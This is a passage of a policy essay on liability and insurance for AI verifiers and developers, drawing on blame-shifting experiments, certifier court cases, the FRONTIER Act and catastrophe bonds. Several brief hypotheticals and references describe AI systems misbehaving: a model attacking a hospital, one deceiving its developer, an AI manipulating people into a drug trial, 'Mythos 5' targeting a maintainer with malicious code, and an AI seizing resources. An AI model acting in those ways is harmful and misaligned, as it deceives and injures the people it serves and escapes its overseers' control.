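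Even when investigators identify everyone at fault, the harm may far exceed what those people can fairly be held responsible for. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers in advance whose specific job is to find and correct dangerous organisational weaknesses. At Y-12, an overseer would have had to work out what the broken equipment and cancelled patrols meant together. If the overseer had failed, everybody would have known whom to blame. Overseers need independence and inside knowledge, but it is hard to have both because people tend to confide in friends.

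### Blaming the delegate

Contracting out involves more parties, and it may also help whoever hired the contractor escape blame. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich. Groups of four divided 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, the dictator, could choose a fair split of five points each, or an unfair split that gave nine points each to the dictator and a second player and one point each to the other two. The dictator could also hand the decision to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose could spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. Bartling and Fischbacher used this punishment to measure blame.

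When the second player made the unfair choice, the punishers took points mainly from that player and very few from the dictator who had delegated. Dictators delegated three times as often when the other players could punish them as when punishment was impossible. About 40% of the second players chose the unfair split, so delegating earned a dictator an average of 6.6 points before punishment, compared with 5 for choosing the fair split.

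In a version with ten rounds, the punishers never learned to blame the dictators more, and the dictators delegated more often as the rounds went on. Dictators who let a die decide also escaped some of the blame, but not as much as those who delegated to a person.

Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that blame shifted to an intermediary even when the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. A government that gives a contractor too little money to do a job safely might avoid blame in the same way. But in *Shifting Blame?* (2018), people who announced an unfair decision through a spokesperson were punished more than those who announced it themselves. The spokespeople tended to express regret, which listeners seemed to take as an attempt to dodge blame.

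These experiments involved small sums, and the punishers in the Zurich game knew exactly who had decided what, which can take years to establish after a real disaster.

### The Erika, PIP and Überlingen

Courts have years to examine a case, and European courts have sometimes spread responsibility much more widely than the students did. The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. RINA, an Italian company that surveys and certifies ships, had certified the Erika, partly on behalf of Malta, whose flag the ship flew. French courts convicted RINA, the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total, which had vetted the ship before chartering it. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the convictions in 2012. RINA was fined only €175,000 but shared liability for about €200 million in damages.

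RINA had argued that it was entitled to Malta's state immunity. The Paris appeal court held that RINA had given up any immunity by taking part in the case. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the same defence in a case about a ferry that RINA had certified for Panama, which sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. It ruled that a company that surveys and certifies ships for a fee is not normally exercising public power, so state immunity need not prevent a European court from hearing the victims' claims.

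Victims most need compensation from a certifier when its client has no money left. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier hired by PIP, approved PIP's quality system after pre-announced visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010 and PIP went into liquidation, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland.

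One German patient argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might break the rules had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. National law would determine whether patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim four months later.

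In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and the Court of Cassation set that reversal aside in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The same certifier had therefore won in Germany and lost in France over the same factory, and an AI verifier working in many countries could face similarly conflicting rulings.

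The EU court's test also favours certifiers that check less carefully, because they find less evidence and so may never come under a duty to investigate. EU rules adopted in April 2017 partly fixed this by requiring an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people, many of them children. Skyguide, a Swiss company, was controlling that part of German airspace. In 2006 a court in Konstanz held Germany liable to the Russian airline for Skyguide's mistakes, because air traffic control was a task of the German state and Germany had never validly transferred it. Germany appealed, but the two sides settled in 2013 before a higher court ruled. The case therefore doesn't establish who is liable when a state delegates properly.

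A Swiss court also tried eight Skyguide employees. In 2007 it convicted four managers and acquitted the other four employees, which distinguishes between individuals roughly as Thompson wants.

### US contractors that followed instructions

In the United States, a federal contractor can often defend itself by showing that it did what the government told it to do. The Supreme Court accepted this defense in 1940 in *Yearsley*, after a company building dikes in the Missouri River for the government washed away almost 100 acres of a nearby farm. The Court held that the company was not liable to the farm's owners because the government had lawfully ordered the work and the company had followed the government's instructions.

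Two Supreme Court decisions in 2026 made the limits of this defence clearer. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on 25 February, detainees had sued GEO, the company that runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. GEO made them clean common areas without pay and could punish refusal with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. Other work paid $1 a day. GEO argued that it shared the government's immunity. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Court held that contractors have only a defence, which fails if they exceeded their instructions or if the instructions were illegal. The trial judge had found no instruction in the contract for GEO to adopt these policies. Because it has only a defence, GEO must wait until its trial is over to appeal, whereas a defendant with immunity can avoid a trial and can appeal immediately if a judge denies that immunity.

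*Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, which the US Supreme Court decided on 22 April 2026, arose from a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor. The Army found that Fluor had let him sign out tools he didn't need, which he used to make the bomb, and had failed to escort him around the base. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the explosion, sued Fluor for negligence. Lower courts dismissed the case because it concerned a war zone. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct Hencely complained of.

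Fluor could still win, as it may argue that the government expressly or tacitly approved much of what went wrong. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense* points out that the Army approved the bomber's employment although it knew of his past involvement with the Taliban.

The same reasoning would probably apply to a company that tests AI models under a federal contract. The company would have a good defence if the government told it to connect a model to the internet and the model attacked a hospital, but not if the contract required a sealed network and the company left a connection open. Testing companies therefore have a reason to ask for detailed safety instructions, which might make officials think harder about containment. But each instruction also moves responsibility towards the government, which is immune from some kinds of lawsuit,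 so a victim could have no claim against either.

### Immunity for licensed AI verifiers

A verifier hired by a developer isn't following a government contract, so it would struggle to use this defence. But the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would stop anyone from suing a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct.

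The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs in public health emergencies. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The claimant would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the bill's rules and officials' recommendations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Claimants could not demand internal documents until a judge had refused any request by the IVO to dismiss the case, so they would have to make a plausible accusation of deliberate wrongdoing before seeing the emails that might support it.

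Few victims would be able to sue under this exception. A verifier that skipped tests to save money would probably still be immune, and negligence like that which the Paris court found in TÜV Rheinland would not be enough to sue. If a cyberattack did $5 billion of damage but injured nobody, the property owners could not sue the verifier even if it had lied. The immunity also applies only to very large harms. An incident that seriously injured 40 people would arguably fall below the bill's threshold, so the victims could still sue for ordinary negligence under state law, whereas 60 people with the same injuries could not.

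The best argument for the immunity is that few organisations would do the work without it. Suppose a developer pays a verifier $5 million a year, the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe is 0.1%, and a court would make the verifier pay for it in one case out of ten. The verifier's expected liability would be $10 million a year, twice its fee. No sensible company would accept that, and one that did might fill its reports with so many warnings that the reports were useless.

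However, a verifier can't lose more than it owns. If it had only $20 million, its expected loss would be about $2,000 a year before legal fees. A small evaluator could therefore take the job without immunity and go bankrupt if a disaster happened. The immunity does most to attract large, wealthy firms, the same firms that could have compensated some of the victims.

It also removes damages as a penalty that might keep a verifier honest. The bill's section on verification sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers but none for an IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings. The IVO could lose its licence, and other laws against lying to the government might apply. The bill does follow Thompson's advice in one respect by requiring a senior person at the IVO to sign each report and certify that it is accurate and that the IVO has no conflicts of interest. The IVO also remains fully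 responsible for any work it subcontracts. But the person who signs would answer mainly to the licensing office and hardly ever to the victims.

A cap on liability would be better than near-total immunity. For example, Congress could make verifiers liable for negligence up to $50 million and require them to insure for that amount. In the example above, the expected cost would be $5,000 a year before legal fees and the insurer's margin. Victims would not get much money, but their lawyers could find out what the verifier had known. RINA still certifies ships and TÜV Rheinland still certifies medical devices, so the threat of being sued doesn't necessarily drive verifiers out of business. The cap is needed because an AI catastrophe could cost far more than the Erika.

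### Protecting the developer

Other proposals protect developers that submit to verification. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certification would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

| Measure | Who is protected | What a victim could still do |
|---|---|---|
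| Ball's proposal | Certified developers, when other people misuse their models | Sue the misuser, or show that the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
| Ohio bill | Verified developers, through a presumption that they took reasonable care | Rebut the presumption |
| Connecticut pilot | Certified companies, to a limited extent | Sue, with a harder case to prove |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers | Sue the developer |

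The FRONTIER Act's immunity at least leaves victims with a claim against the company that built the model and earned money from it. Under Ball's plan, if an anonymous hacker used a certified model to disable a hospital's computers, the hospital might have no claim worth bringing. Combining the two protections would be especially harmful, because neither the developer nor the verifier would have to pay for a careless certificate.

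The Ohio approach seems the safest of the three that protect developers, because a victim could still show that the verifier had missed something obvious.

### Insurers that risk their own money

The compulsory insurance that AI Frontiers favours would replace this approach. An insurer that wrongly approves a dangerous model has to pay for the damage, so it has a much better reason to look carefully than a verifier, which has usually collected its fee by the time anything goes wrong.

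The classic precedent is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which began selling insurance and inspections together in 1866, when boiler explosions were common in the United States. If its inspector missed a crack, Hartford had to pay for any explosion that resulted.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) makes the fullest case for using insurers in this way. Cristian Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the research predates the job. Trout argues that AI developers have too little reason to be careful, because they are racing each other and each would rather let its competitors pay for safety research. An insurer that covers several developers gains from research that makes them all safer. Fire insurers in Philadelphia encouraged brick construction in the 1700s for much the same reason, since a fireproof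 house also protects its neighbours.

Nuclear power is Trout's best evidence that insurers can judge risks with very little data. By the 1970s, insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout considers roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000. With 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate implies a serious incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200. Serious incidents are too rare for anyone to know the true rate precisely, but the lack of accidents evidently didn't reassure the insurers. Critical safety incidents at US plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers some of the credit. Insurers inspect plants and rate their safety, but a strict public regulator does too, which makes it hard to tell how much the insurers contributed.

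An insurer has money at stake only if its client might have to pay somebody. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, therefore argue that compulsory insurance probably won't work without liability behind it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that under current US law, a developer that takes all the standard precautions is unlikely to be liable when somebody misuses its model. He wants courts to treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite, where people must pay for any harm they cause even if they were careful. If legislators instead shielded certified developers from lawsuits, insurers would lose much of their reason to prevent accidents.

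Insurers can also reduce their own losses without making anyone safer. Trout acknowledges that lawyers supplied by some cyber insurers have stopped investigators from telling a client what caused a breach, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the client less likely to lose a lawsuit but more likely to suffer another breach. Clearer liability helps reduce this problem. After US states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers' engineers worked to prevent accidents, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved in that period, partly because of the insurers.

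A harder problem is that insurers may not be able to tell which developers are careful. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the safety controls clients describe exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify such things. Trout is more optimistic, because cyber insurers now continuously scan clients' systems for weaknesses and insist on certain security measures. But scanning for those weaknesses is easier than finding out whether a model would deceive its developer.

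AI insurers would therefore need evaluators, which suggests combining the two approaches. If the insurer chose and paid the evaluator, the evaluator would work for someone who wanted to know about problems before issuing a policy. Developers would still shop around for a lenient insurer, but leniency would cost that insurer money if the model caused harm. This gives insurers an advantage over Hadfield and Clark's competing verifiers, at least for accidents that an insurer can afford to cover.

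### A $1 billion policy and a $100 billion loss

For the largest disasters, this advantage mostly disappears. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The insurer has no stake in the other $99 billion. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. That would save society an expected $100 million a year but save the insurer only $1 million, so an insurer that cared only about money would not insist on the safeguard.

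The insurer might insist on the safeguard if it also prevented smaller accidents. Cutting the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1% would save the insurer another $20 million, just enough to justify the cost. Insurance should therefore work fairly well at encouraging precautions against frequent, moderate harm, such as better monitoring of AI agents that use the internet. It would do little to encourage precautions that matter only in an extreme disaster, such as stopping a model from helping to create a pandemic.

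The developer would be liable for the rest, but could pay only until it ran out of money. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay what it owes judgment-proof. A company with $30 billion to lose would gain $30 million a year from the safeguard and should buy it if it believed the numbers. A company with only $5 billion to lose would gain $5 million a year, which would not be enough to justify buying it.

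Even $1 billion of cover may be hard to find. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance, because insurers are reluctant to cover lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. If the law simply required insurance, large companies like Google and Microsoft could buy it from their own subsidiaries, which would have little independence from the companies they were meant to check.

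### Ways to cover the rest

Nuclear power again offers a partial solution. Each large US plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress has capped the industry's liability at about that amount. Weil objects that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing disasters, since operators have no financial reason to worry about harm above it.

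Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a version for AI in which frontier developers share liability for losses that one of them can't pay. Each would then have a reason to watch the others and share safety technology. They might also set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as many large US law firms have. Trout favours a mutual too, because no single developer would control its board. If developers refused to form one, Trout would have the government require insurance companies to offer cover through a joint pool.

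Shared liability could also spread a disaster through the industry. If a developer with $20 billion caused a $100 billion loss, four competitors would split the remaining $80 billion, owing $20 billion each, and some of them might fail. Developers would also have to show competitors how their models work. A mutual insurer could limit this disclosure by using its own inspectors, but the developers who owned it might prefer inspectors who didn't ask for expensive changes.

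Another proposal, from AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), is for AI developers to use catastrophe bonds, as insurers already do for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a company set up for the purpose, and the developer pays them a high rate of interest. If a disaster of the kind defined in the bond occurs, the money goes towards the damages and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they eventually get it back.

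The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that on top for taking such an uncertain risk, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could raise about $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, still at most 5% of a $100 billion loss.

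The disaster is also hard to define. If investors waited for a court to award damages, victims might wait years for payment. Using a measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment, but the event might not match the harm people suffered. The article suggests setting the money aside when the event occurs and paying it out after a court has confirmed who is liable.

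To reward safe developers, the interest rate would depend partly on an independent index of their safety practices. This index would be much like a credit rating, so developers shouldn't be allowed to choose who compiles it.

Weil proposes using lawsuits over smaller accidents to make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part and some suffer serious side effects. Those people could sue for their injuries, and the court would add punitive damages because the same deceptive behaviour might have caused something much worse. Weil calls such cases warning shots. If a developer and its insurers could pay at most $1 billion per case, it would take about 100 warning shots for every $100 billion catastrophe to make the developer pay for the full risk. Payments from only ten would cover a tenth of it.

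A warning shot can also lead to damages only if a victim has a claim. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted refused its malicious code, so there might have been little to sue over. Trout (2024) adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that courts would have to guess the size of the larger risk, that damages for that risk might be unconstitutional, and that developers might find good lawyers a better investment than safety.

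Trout proposes instead to make developers pay the government for the risk before they train a model. The government would act as insurer of last resort and charge a fee for each large training run. If it estimated a 0.2% chance that a run would lead to a $100 billion disaster, the fee would be $200 million. A $20 million safeguard that halved the risk would cut the fee by $100 million, so even a company that could never pay for the disaster would save money by adopting the safeguard.

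| Arrangement | Amount at stake in a $100 billion disaster | Expected yearly saving from halving a 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bonds at first | $0.5 billion | $0.5 million |
| One insurance policy | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Catastrophe bonds later | $5 billion | $5 million |
| Pool the size of the nuclear industry's | $16 billion | $16 million |
| Fee for the full risk, with one training run a year | $100 billion | $100 million |

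In this example, only the fee is enough by itself to make a $20 million safeguard worth buying, although a pool and a developer's own assets could be enough together. But the fee depends entirely on the estimate of the risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and pay them for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. If the experts expected 10% of their colleagues to call a risk serious and 30% did, those who had called it serious would earn a reward. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as most of the others are honest. The government could ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee, to remove the temptation to understate a risk.

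The fee also has to depend on what a developer does. The US government used to charge nuclear plants for a similar guarantee according to their maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it. A fee based only on the computing power used to train a model would have the same flaw. To lower the fee for a safeguard, the experts would need evidence that it worked from somebody who had tested the model.
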